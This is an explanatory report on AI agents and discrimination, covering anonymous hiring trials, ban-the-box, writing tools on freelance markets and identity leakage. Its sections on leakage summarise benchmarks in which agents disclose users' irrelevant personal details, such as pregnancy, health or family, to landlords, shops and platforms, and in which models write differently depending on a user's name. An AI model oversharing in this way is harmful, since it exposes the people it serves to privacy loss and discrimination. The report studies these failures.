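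Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. An anonymous customer is worth less to a retailer because the retailer can't personalise prices, build a profile or sell the data. Mukherjee and Chang expect retailers to ban agents in their terms of service, demand proof that the customer is human, or close accounts they suspect. Shahidi and colleagues report that platforms are already using lawsuits, tighter terms and instructions in their websites' robots.txt files to keep outside agents away. Platforms may have reasons other than discrimination, since agents add traffic that someone has to pay for and can take away content or customers.

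The robots.txt file is only a request, and many crawlers ignore it. Active blocking is still rare, at 2 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites, according to research that Kang and colleagues cite. Their own results suggest that a shop could recognise the common agents if it wanted to enforce a ban. The shop can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself, but an agent that pretends to be a human shopper may break the shop's terms.

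Mukherjee and Chang think a ban on agents would presumably be legal under current US law, since private businesses can set their own terms. They argue that it should not be legal, because it restores the seller's ability to discriminate, and they compare compulsory identification to the pass laws that forced free Black Americans to carry papers. The comparison is strained, because a ban on agents applies to everyone, not only Black people, and leaves shoppers in the same position as nearly all online shoppers today.

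A more ordinary legal challenge would also struggle. Title II of the Civil Rights Act, which they cite on refusal of service, covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but not most shops, although other federal and state laws fill some of the gap. Because a ban treats all groups alike on its face, a challenger would probably have to argue disparate impact by showing that the ban falls harder on a protected group. If the first people to use agents are mostly wealthy, as Mukherjee and Chang predict, the figures would show the opposite.

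Shops' third option is to admit agents that identify the people they represent. Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Approved agents sign their requests cryptographically and can tell the merchant whether the customer has an account or has dealt with it before. Visa lists "preserving visibility into the consumer behind the agent" among the problems it wants to solve for merchants. This is more attractive to retailers than a ban because they keep both the sale and the customer profile, but it removes the reason for using an agent to stay anonymous.

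## What recipients use instead when a cue disappears

An employer who receives two hundred applications without names still has to interview somebody, and will choose by whatever the applications do show. This is an example of substitution, in which a recipient who loses one signal relies more on the others. AI agents can cause it by leaving out the user's name, which makes the recipient rely more on the text, the school and the work history. They can also cause it by writing everybody a good letter, because the letter then no longer helps to tell applicants apart and the recipient may go back to relying on the name.

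### Guessing ability from a group and a letter

Suppose an employer measures ability in points and believes that applicants from group A average 60 and applicants from group B average 50. Within each group, ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. The employer can't see ability but can score each applicant's letter. The score equals the applicant's ability plus random noise, because good workers sometimes write bad letters. By Bayes' rule, the employer's best estimate is

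estimate = (1 − w) × group average + w × letter score

where w = 100 / (100 + variance of the noise). Take two applicants, one from each group, whose letters both score 70:

- If letters are informative, with a noise variance of 25, then w is 0.8. The employer puts the applicant from A at 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68 and the applicant from B at 66.
- If letters are uninformative, with a noise variance of 900, then w is 0.1. The estimates are 61 and 52.

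The letters are equally good in both cases, but the gap between the two applicants grows from 2 points to 9. It grows by the same amount if the employer is wrong to believe that group B averages 50, a mistake that an informative letter would have mostly corrected.

Not everyone in group B loses. An applicant from B whose letter scores 35 goes from an estimate of 38 to one of 48.5. Less information pulls everybody towards their group's average, which hurts the strong members of group B and helps the weak ones. Whether the group as a whole gets more interviews or fewer depends on how selective the employer is:

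| Estimate needed for an interview | Letters | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Informative | 50% | 13% |
| 60 | Uninformative | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 45 | Informative | 95% | 71% |
| 45 | Uninformative | nearly 100% | 94% |

When employers stop trusting letters, a selective one shuts out almost all of group B, while a lenient one lets nearly everybody through and the gap between the groups shrinks from 24 points to 6. Substitution should therefore do the most harm where few applicants succeed, such as a job with fifty applicants. It should do less harm in a market like American renting, where more than half of inquiries got replies even under the least favoured names.

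When the name is hidden, the employer can no longer use the applicant's group average. If the groups are equally large, both applicants with a 70-point letter then get an estimate of 67.5 when letters are informative and about 57 when they carry little information. The applicant from B gains 1.5 points from anonymity in the first case and nearly 5 in the second, so hiding the name helps that applicant more once letters become less informative.

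All of this concerns statistical discrimination. A penalty that comes from dislike stays the same whatever the letter says.

### Trials that took names off applications

*Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reviews trials of anonymous hiring by several European governments and city administrations. In Gothenburg, Sweden, parts of the city administration hid applicants' identities between 2004 and 2006. Women and applicants of non-Western origin both got more interviews, but only women got more job offers. In a large Dutch city, the administration invited fewer applicants with foreign-sounding names to interviews when it could see the names, and the difference disappeared when it couldn't. Job offers there were about equal for the two groups either way.

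The French trial, which had the best design, produced the opposite result. In 2010 and 2011, the public employment service offered anonymous résumés to about 1,000 firms in eight local labour markets. Firms could decline, and those that accepted were randomly assigned to receive résumés with or without names. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that anonymity made firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. Women did better without names when they competed with men, although about half of the vacancies attracted applicants of only one sex. Krause and colleagues add that recruiters had tended to invite people similar to themselves, and that anonymity ended this.

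One of Behaghel and colleagues' two explanations for the harm to minority candidates is that the firms that volunteered for the trial were unrepresentative. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that these firms had been more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. The trial therefore hid names from recruiters who had been using them partly in minority candidates' favour.

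The other explanation is substitution. The participating firms had given less weight to interrupted work histories and other bad signs when the candidate belonged to a minority. A recruiter who sees a two-year gap on a résumé with an immigrant family's name and an address in a poor suburb may reason that other employers turned the candidate away unfairly, and forgive the gap. Without the name and address, the recruiter can't make that allowance and relies more on the work history, which earlier discrimination may already have damaged. Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, lists as a general limit of the method that recruiters may read such details unfavourably when they don't know the candidate's background.

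Germany ran its trial after a correspondence experiment found that applicants with Turkish-sounding names were 14 percentage points less likely to get an interview. Eight organisations volunteered, including four international companies and three public administrations. For a year, they hid applicants' names, photographs, gender, nationality, age, disability and marital status until they had sent interview invitations. They also hid the dates of past jobs and showed only how long each had lasted, because dates can reveal age.

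In most of the nine hiring processes that Krause and colleagues examined, when applications were anonymous, women and migrants were invited to interviews about as often as other applicants with similar qualifications. Whether this was an improvement depended on the employer. Women's chances seem to have risen in two processes, while in others little changed or a group lost an advantage it had before.

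One employer's results show how unreliable these comparisons are. It reviewed 809 anonymous applications from people aged about 20. Migrants' chance of an interview was 30 points higher than in the previous year, when names were visible. Women's chance was 14 points lower compared with people who had applied earlier in the same round, before the employer began to hide names. But only about 24 of the 809 applicants (3 percent) were migrants, and there were only 129 earlier applicants. Krause and colleagues had no random assignment and doubted the quality of the comparison groups, so they treat their results as indications only.

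In 2017, the Australian public service found a small effect in the same direction as in France. Its behavioural economics unit had about 2,100 public servants shortlist candidates for an invented senior job, some with the candidates' names and some without. Those who saw names were 2.9 percent more likely to shortlist women and 3.2 percent less likely to shortlist men than those who didn't. Minority candidates also did slightly better when named. Because this was an exercise, the officials may have been more careful about fairness than they would be with a real vacancy.

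These results conflict less than they seem to, because anonymity makes an employer treat groups more alike at the first stage, which helps applicants it had been turning away and hurts those it had been favouring. Employers that volunteer to hire anonymously are more likely to have been favouring minority applicants already. Krause and colleagues note that most of the German organisations already had measures to promote minority groups, and they expect that a typical German employer would have shown larger benefits. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by requiring a random sample of reluctant employers to hire anonymously, and the French problem with work histories could arise at those employers too.

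An agent can leave out its user's name without the employer's agreement, so agents could bring anonymity to the firms that declined to take part in the French trial. The user could also leave the name on for an employer known to recruit minorities. But in the trials, the employer or the employment service hid every applicant's name, so a missing name revealed nothing about the applicant. If only some people's agents leave out names, an employer may guess that those applicants belong to groups with a reason to hide.

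The German recruiters found that blacking out details by hand took a lot of time and let mistakes through. Standard application forms without the sensitive fields worked best and made applicants easier to compare. An agent could fill in such a form from an ordinary résumé in seconds.

### Hiding a criminal record but not the name

American "ban the box" laws hide a different cue, the applicant's criminal record. They remove the checkbox about it from the application form and postpone the question until later in the hiring process, but employers still see the applicant's name. This is close to the worked example, with the record in place of the letter. An employer who can no longer see who has a record can use race to guess.

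For a 2018 study, Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred application forms from asking about criminal records. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43 percent more after it. Black applicants without a record lost the most, because they could no longer show that they had none. White applicants with a record gained, since employers tended to assume they had none.

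Doleac and Hansen's 2020 study measured employment, whereas Agan and Starr's experiment measured only callbacks. The study compared places that passed these laws at different times, and found that employment among young Black men without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points after the laws passed. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, because other things may have changed in the same places at the same time, but the two results are consistent.

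A well-meaning agent could do the same damage by leaving anything awkward, such as a conviction, a gap or a dismissal, out of its users' applications while keeping their names on them. Recipients will learn that silence about these things means little, and may guess based on the group they associate with the name. A Black user with a clean record would do better if the agent mentioned it. But if every agent with good news reports it, employers will treat silence as bad news, and users with something to hide will be exposed anyway.

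### When software improves everybody's writing

Hiding a name or a record removes a cue on purpose, but writing tools can also weaken one by accident. Economists have two explanations for why employers care how well an application reads. In the signalling view, which goes back to work by Michael Spence in 1973, a good letter is evidence of ability because able workers find the effort of writing one easier or more worthwhile. In the clarity view, a good letter only makes the applicant's qualifications easier to see. A writing tool should therefore make a good letter unreliable as evidence of ability, while making the applicant's qualifications clearer.

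Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, tested this on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Of the 480,948 new jobseekers who registered in the summer of 2021, a random half got software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. The software was not generative, so it couldn't write paragraphs for them. People who had the tool made about 5 percent fewer errors in their profiles, and the worst writers improved most.

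Employers hired 3.1 percent of the people without the tool within a month. The hiring rate was 8 percent higher with the tool, an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point. Applicants with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for different wages, so the change came from employers. If the tool had misled employers into hiring worse workers, those workers should have received lower ratings. Private ratings averaged 8.63 out of 10 without the tool and 8.56 with it, which is no detectable difference, and employers rehired both groups equally often.

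Wiles and colleagues take this as support for the clarity view. The ratings are a slightly insensitive test, because most people hired with the tool would have been hired anyway, and only the few extra hires could have disappointed employers. The data make it unlikely that those extra hires scored a full standard deviation below the rest, but a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The experiment also covered only newcomers, who competed against everyone already on the site, so employers had little reason to change how they read applications.

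Employers had a reason to use other cues once a tool wrote whole letters for a large part of the market. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its Plus plan or higher a button that produced a cover letter from the job description. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs over eight months around that date. Employers could not see who had used the button. Within a few months the button had produced about one letter in six, and users sent more than three quarters of those letters within a minute of clicking.

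Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter matched the job description by comparing the important words in both. Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations. People whose earlier letters were generic gained the most. Access to the tool may also have raised callbacks by about 5 percent, but that estimate is not robust.

Meanwhile, employers gave the letters less weight. Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation better matched to the job went with a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.24 points, and the link between letters and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool, but also by 36 percent for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group probably came from ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own would have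 benefited less from them too, because employers could not tell which letters those were. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted letters by about half, while newer employers discounted them by a little over a quarter.

After losing a cue, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores, which the site computes from past jobs and reviews. The weight of these scores in callbacks rose by 22 percent. The weight of the asking price did not change significantly, and neither did overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. Employers seem to have quickly found a workable replacement, but it favours people who already have reviews, and Cui and colleagues warn that newcomers may find it harder to enter the market.

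Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site to find out who loses when letters are no longer informative. They had a language model rate how well each application fitted its job. Before the new tools, a one standard deviation better fit helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put in more time wrote better-fitting applications and were more likely to finish the job. Among letters written with the site's tool, more effort went with a worse fit. After the tools spread, fit no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

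The researchers used the older data to estimate each worker's ability and cost of doing the job, then simulated the market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win jobs by bidding less. Other visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

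The simulation is a worst case because it removes the signal completely and doesn't let employers respond by adding a test or an interview question. In practice, Cui and colleagues found that well-matched letters still drew more callbacks, though the link was half as strong as before. Experiments with entrepreneurs and job candidates by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright also suggest a smaller loss of information than the simulation does. Generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

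*Labor market signals* (2026) adds a reason why better letters may not help the people who send them. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but recruiters did not invite them to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which had little influence on recruiters in the first place. (Recruiters who learned that applicants had used AI valued good human-written letters more, which makes suspicion of AI a separate problem.)

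The proofreading result and the Freelancer.com results are compatible. Proofreading makes the applicant's own facts easier to read, while a letter built from the job description mostly repeats the employer's own words, so the employer learns little about the applicant. Drafting agents can do either, but one that asks its user about past work and writes up the answers clearly should preserve more information than one that works from the advertisement alone.

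### Whether better writing narrows gaps between groups

Zimbabwe Independent's *AI helps job seekers proofread resumes* quotes Wiles as saying that writing assistance could put people who apply for jobs in a second language "on more equal footing with native English speakers". This hopeful prediction assumes that some groups lose replies because of how they write, and that software can fix the writing. The evidence supports part of this prediction, since the weakest writers improved most in all three markets where researchers measured the letters or profiles.

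Wiles and colleagues' experiment doesn't clearly show that the writing tool narrowed the hiring gap between native and non-native English speakers. Errors fell more for people outside the main English-speaking countries. Their chance of finding work rose by 8.4 percent, against 7.35 percent for people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, a difference that is not statistically significant. The English-speaking group had started out about twice as likely to find work. Together with the overall hiring rate, that implies the chance of finding work rose from roughly 2.6 to 2.8 percent outside those four countries and from roughly 5.2 to 5.6 percent within them. The ratio between the groups barely changed and the gap in percentage points grew slightly, though the estimates are so uncertain that it could as easily have shrunk. Country is also only a rough proxy for native language.

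The gloomy prediction is that recipients who can't learn anything from the text will go back to names, schools and referrals, because they need some way to choose. *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, from Knowledge at Wharton, points out that a firm doesn't keep cutting the salary until one applicant is left, so it may have to sort through 250 people or more. Agents could make this worse by adding applicants. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion as applying gets easier, and more applications for the same number of interviews means a higher cutoff. In the worked example, group B lost almost everything when the cutoff was high. Freelancer.com limits how many applications each member can send, and Cui and colleagues think this may be why applications there didn't surge after the tool was introduced.

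Ban the box is the best evidence that employers fall back on race when they lose a more useful signal. It isn't evidence about letters, because most employers probably learned much less from a letter than from a criminal record. Employers on Freelancer.com fell back on reviews, which are at least about the worker. A first-time jobseeker or a student applying for a flat has no reviews, so the next best signal could well be a school, a mutual acquaintance or a name.

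There is also some evidence against the theory behind this prediction. London letting agents who learned the applicant's job discriminated about as much as before, so missing information may not be the main cause of the gap there. Rental messages also often contain little information that could be lost. The American rental experiment used one stock sentence, so it already shows how managers respond when the text tells them nothing useful about the applicant.

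None of these writing studies separates applicants by race or gender in its main results, and only Wiles and colleagues' comparison of countries comes close to separating them by native language. The two predictions can both be right, since better writing can remove the disadvantage that came from people's own texts while employers put more weight on names. The total gap would grow or shrink depending on which change is larger. To find out, researchers would have to vary the name and the letter independently, in a market where employers know that most letters come from software. They would need to include both plain and polished letters, and to offer some employers a substitute, such as a work sample, to see whether they use it instead of the name.

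## What still reveals the user after the name is removed

Leakage is identity information that someone can still recover from a message after the name and other explicit fields are removed. Suppose a woman in Singapore has an agent ask about a flat without giving her name. The agent mentions that she speaks Tamil, helps at a temple and is expecting a baby in March, and it keeps a few phrases from her own notes. These details and her wording give the landlord a fair idea of who she is.

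The Tamil and the temple are part of the message's content, which can point to a group in the same way as a name. The user's own phrases can reveal a dialect or traces of a first language. The pregnancy is a fact that the agent volunteered from its instructions or its memory of the user, although the landlord didn't need it. (A model that knows the user's name may also word the whole message differently, which is a separate problem.)

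Leakage leads to discrimination only if the recipient notices the information and acts on it. Most researchers instead test whether a program can guess the writer's group, which is easier to measure. The US rental experiment found a 5.6-point gap between white and Black names. If managers treat nameless renters they recognise as Black like renters with Black names, and everyone else like renters with white names, the remaining gap is r × 5.6 points, where r is the share of Black renters they recognise. That is 4.2 points if they recognise three in four, and about half a point if they recognise one in ten. A program's success rate may be far above r, because managers working through an inbox aren't trying to guess anyone's race.

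### Languages, clubs and interests

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an anonymised résumé reveal the applicant's race and gender. They had a language model write 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then gave each résumé short lists of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque, and a woman might bake pastries. The rest of the résumé stayed the same.

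Language models guessed ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.925 and 0.911 respectively on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. Tan and colleagues then removed the lists one at a time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash still scored about 0.97 for ethnicity with only the languages left, and 0.13 with no lists left. Its gender guesses depended on the other lists. It scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

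Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the models on clubs and volunteering without languages. Their results therefore leave open whether an agent could hide a user's ethnicity by deleting only the languages.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, filled this gap by giving every applicant the same language entry, professional English. They wrote 20 résumés for well-paid professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. One version had no cues. The other 30 had a few sentences about community involvement, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, which they call explicit, community and subtle, with two texts for each combination of background and strength. All versions of a résumé were identical, character for character, up to those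 sentences.

Nine open-weight models read each résumé on its own and either named a background or answered that they couldn't tell. They named the intended background 75.7 percent of the time. With explicit cues, every model was always right. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent across models. Random guessing among five backgrounds would score 20 percent, but a model that often declines to name one can score lower. Chen and Xiao report that the models tended to name a group even when the cues were faint.

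So deleting the languages is not enough. Software can remove a languages field by rule, but someone has to rewrite or cut sentences about community work. An agent can do this easily, and it would have removed every cue in both experiments, because the researchers put all the cues in an optional section at the end of the résumé. Real résumés also have cues in more important sections. An agent can leave out a temple's food drive, but if it leaves out a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, the applicant loses a qualification.

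The size of the problem on real résumés is also unclear, because the researchers chose informative cues. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, while many people's hobbies reveal little about them.

People can read these cues as well as programs can. Tan and colleagues asked 32 working professionals in Singapore to guess the gender and ethnicity behind five résumés each, and revealed the four lists one by one. With no lists showing, the participants answered 87.5 percent of the time that they couldn't determine the ethnicity. With all four, this fell to 3.8 percent, and they never mistook one ethnicity for another. Their final F1 scores were 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. But the researchers had told them to guess and pointed them to the relevant lines. A recruiter who spends a minute on the same page may not notice the applicant's hobbies.

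Recognising an applicant's group also doesn't always change the decision. Chen and Xiao's models usually identified the background but gave nearly the same suitability scores, with any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues did find differences. In their cleanest test, four models chose between a résumé with a line listing the applicant's languages and the same résumé without it, for jobs with no language requirement. The version suggesting a Chinese applicant had the highest win rate with all four models. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 points with one model to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini. Some of this lead could reflect a sensible guess that Mandarin is useful in a city where three quarters of residents are Chinese.

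With GPT-5 mini, if an agent had removed an applicant's languages to hide her ethnicity, the shortened résumé would usually have lost to the full one. Counting ties as half a win, the Chinese-associated version won 89 percent of its comparisons with the résumé that had no languages line, and the version for the lowest-scoring group won about 76 percent.

The best evidence on human decisions comes from the anonymous hiring trials. In the Dutch city where hiding names closed the gap in interview invitations, the other details in the applications revealed too little to maintain the gap, or were too easy to overlook. But the city had chosen to run the trial, and a recruiter determined to avoid a group could have looked harder for clues.

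### What is left of a writer's style

An agent that writes a message from a few instructions mostly uses its own style. Many people instead write a draft and ask the model to polish it, which changes the wording but not the facts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how much a text still reveals about its writer after a model rewrites it. They trained classifiers on texts by people whose gender, age, politics or personality was known, to predict these traits from the writing. Three language models then rewrote the texts, following instructions such as "rephrase" or "correct the grammar", and the researchers ran the same classifiers on the new versions.

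After the rewriting, the classifiers got worse at predicting every trait but still did better than chance. They kept about two thirds of their advantage over random guessing for gender but lost nearly all of it for age. The gender and party results come from 710 congressional texts, so the exact figures may not apply to job applications.

The new errors were also skewed. After rewriting, the classifiers labelled slightly more authors as male, and many more as older and as Democratic. Polishing a letter can therefore make its author seem to belong to a different group, as well as hide her own, and whether this helps her depends on whom the recipient prefers.

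A writer's first language is harder to erase than a name. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to predict an author's native language from the title and abstract of a scientific paper. The labels covered eight groups, with American and British English counted separately, and the test set was 1,200 papers about language technology. Such abstracts contain few errors, so the models had to rely on subtler habits, such as how often writers use articles and subordinate clauses.

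For abstracts of papers published up to 2015, the better model was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, it was right 47.5 percent of the time. Its most common mistake was to label a paper as American English. It recognised 56 percent of the British abstracts before rewriting and 11 percent afterwards. Chinese authors remained the easiest to identify. The model found 53 percent of them after rewriting, down from 92 percent, but when it labelled a rewritten abstract as Chinese, it was right 92 percent of the time.

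| Trait | Chance | Original text | After AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (Sourati and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Political party (Sourati and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Age group (Sourati and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| First language (Utami and Sasano, papers up to 2015) | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

*All figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.*

Utami and Sasano also compared papers from different years without rewriting them. Accuracy had already fallen to 65 percent for papers from 2016 to 2022, around the time good machine translation arrived. It was 63 percent for papers from 2023 to 2025, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. They couldn't tell which authors had used AI, and they inferred each author's native language from names and universities, a method that will sometimes be wrong.

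Both rewriting experiments may understate what a program could recover about the writer, because their classifiers were trained on ordinary texts and then tested on rewritten ones. A company that receives thousands of polished messages could train a classifier on those, and it might pick up differences that the classifiers in the experiments missed. But a three-line rental inquiry has much less style to analyse than an abstract. Both experiments tested only programs, so we don't know whether a landlord would notice the differences that remain after rewriting.

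AI can also change a text while the person is writing it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also moved the Indian writers towards Western styles, affecting both what they wrote and how they wrote it. This shift could help applicants who expect discrimination to hide their background, but they haven't asked for it and may not notice it.

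### What agents pick up from their owners

Agents that work for the same person for months can pick up some of that person's habits. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, using Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and their owners are supposed only to watch. Each agent is publicly linked to its owner's Twitter account. The researchers matched 10,659 agents to their owners and compared their writing on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and style.

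On 37 of the 43 features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067. The strongest was 0.174, for the use of capital letters, which means the owner's habit accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between agents. Earlier research found a correlation of about 0.10 to 0.15 between one person's style on two different platforms.

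These resemblances are too faint for a recipient to identify anybody, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether readers could infer an owner's race or gender. But the resemblances do mean that an agent's text is not completely generic, even when the agent chooses the words itself. Agents without a public profile description resembled their owners about as much as the rest did, so the similarity probably doesn't come only from owners describing a personality for their agent. Luo and colleagues think agents pick it up through everyday use, but they couldn't see the private settings files, where some owners may have asked for this style.

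The agents' posts also contained plain facts about their owners. Just over a third of agents (34.6 percent) had revealed at least one personal detail that was not in their public profile. These were the most common kinds:

| Detail revealed | Share of all agents |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 27.3% |
| Location | 12.1% |
| Family or other relationships | 6.1% |
| Daily routines | 4.6% |
| Finances | 4.0% |
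| Health | 1.0% |

Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to reveal something, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance.

A language model identified these disclosures, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 12 percent were false alarms. Some owners may have told their agents to share the details, and the agents may have made some of them up. An agent on a social network also has to find something to post about, and its owner is an obvious subject. An agent that writes to a landlord has a narrower job, so it could disclose personal details at a quite different rate.

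### Facts that the task does not need

Researchers have built tests closer to this narrower job. They give an agent a task and an invented person's details, decide in advance which details the task needs, and count any others that appear in the agent's messages.

How much an agent reveals about its user depends heavily on its memory. *HEAMS* (2026) compares memory systems for agents across 729 tasks. A model given the whole memory revealed 51 percent of the details it should have withheld. Without any memory, it revealed 1 percent, but it also left out most of the details that the task allowed. A system that looked up only what seemed necessary cut the leaks to 17 percent, but the share of permitted details it included also fell, from 97 to 57 percent. A renter might lose a flat because the agent didn't mention her steady job.

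In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had two agents talk to each other, one representing the user and the other playing someone the user had to deal with, such as a landlord or an employer. The user's agent had an average of 147 facts about the user. In six-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B revealed 0.8 percent of the facts it should have kept private, and Qwen3 4B revealed 4.7 percent. Qwen also shared more of the facts essential to the task, 46 percent compared with Llama's 25 percent. None of the seven models shared most of what was needed while keeping the rest private.

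These rates are much lower than the 51 percent in *HEAMS*, but they are shares of different totals. *HEAMS* has fewer than three forbidden details per task, so a 51 percent rate means about 1.3 leaked details. If 100 of a user's 147 facts should be withheld from a landlord, a 4.7 percent rate means nearly five. A recipient needs only one revealing fact, so the number of leaks matters more than the rate.

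Leaks also add up. Sharma and colleagues found up to three times as much leakage in six turns as in one, which is a reason for an agent to keep negotiations short. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model worked through 48 tasks for each user and by the end had revealed about 26 percent of the facts at least once where they didn't belong. This matters most when the same recipient, such as a rental platform, sees many of the messages.

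A platform can also watch what an agent does on its pages. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of relevant and irrelevant facts about invented customers and had them shop for those customers on Amazon and eBay. For example, a customer who needs glucose test strips might also be recently divorced. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on products for single mothers. In one set of runs on Amazon, agents using GPT-4o openly revealed irrelevant facts 182 times by typing and 905 times by clicking. A filter that checks only outgoing text would miss most of these disclosures.

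These tests count every unnecessary fact an agent shares. Many of these facts reveal nothing about race or gender, such as a preference for Bluetooth in Roh and colleagues' examples, but others are strong identity cues, such as a pregnancy or a place of worship. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that agents sent about 3.7 unnecessary personal items each time they used an outside tool, and that medical information appeared even in travel and workplace requests. None of these tests measured how recipients treated the user afterwards.

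A fact can also affect a message without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave a model 15 stored facts about a user and had it do routine writing. It then tested whether an observer could tell from the text if a particular fact, such as a pregnancy, was among the 15. Some of this information leaked even when the model never stated the fact. An observer has to know what to look for, so a data company is a more realistic worry than a landlord.

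Telling the agent to be discreet may not work. Roh and colleagues tested an instruction not to use irrelevant information on 13 of their invented customers. The oversharing rate rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent, perhaps because the warning drew the model's attention to that information. The trial was small and tested only one wording, so it mainly shows that developers have to test such instructions before relying on them.

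Training seems more promising. In *It Takes Two*, a model trained to judge which facts suit which situation kept its total leakage over the 48 tasks below 5 percent. But later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model worse at choosing which remembered facts belong in a given message, such as an email to a landlord.

The simplest remedy is to keep irrelevant facts from the agent. When Roh and colleagues removed them before a shopping agent began, shoppers gained privacy and the agent completed up to 17.9 percentage points more of its tasks. In a rental agent, one program could select the move-in date, budget and proof of income, and another could write the message using only those details.

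The researchers knew which facts were irrelevant because they had invented the customers. But a fact about a real user can be both useful and revealing. The woman in Singapore may need a building with a lift because she is pregnant. Her agent should know that she needs a lift, but neither the agent nor the landlord needs to know why.

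## How drafting models write differently for different users

Suppose Daniel Kuhn and Daniela Kuhn give an AI agent identical notes about identical careers and ask it for a job application. Neither mentions gender, but the agent can see their first names. If it words Daniela's application differently, or suggests that she ask for less money, the difference comes from the model, because the two requests differ only in the first name.

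A language model can write differently for different users because it picks each word according to what is likely to follow the text it has already read, including the user's name. In its training text, names appear alongside certain jobs, salaries, hobbies and family roles, so a name makes some words and numbers slightly more likely. This can change the draft's wording, its claims about the user or the asking price.

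Let f(m, n) be the draft that a model writes from the material m for a user named n, and let R again be the chance of a positive answer. The model's use of Daniela's name then costs her

R(Daniela, f(m, Daniel)) − R(Daniela, f(m, Daniela))

This is how much better she would do if she applied under her own name with the text the model writes for Daniel. Any discrimination against her name comes on top of it. The experiments on drafting and advice vary the name and compare what the model writes, but they don't send the results to employers or sellers. They can therefore show that the model's text depends on the name, but not how much worse the user does as a result.

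### Thirty German profiles and forty names

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues tested this on whole résumés. They drew 30 profiles at random from a German job-matching service. Each profile was a completed questionnaire about skills, experience and preferences, with no name, age, gender or ethnicity. They paired each profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women, and set every age to 40. Each man shared a surname with a woman, as with Daniel and Daniela Kuhn. Every model wrote a résumé for all 1,200 combinations and was told to fill any gaps with realistic details.

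The researchers then anonymised the résumés, as a careful employer might, by deleting the personal details and any other mention of the name. German job titles often reveal gender, so the researchers neutralised those too. For example, *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) both became *Kauf-mann/-frau*.

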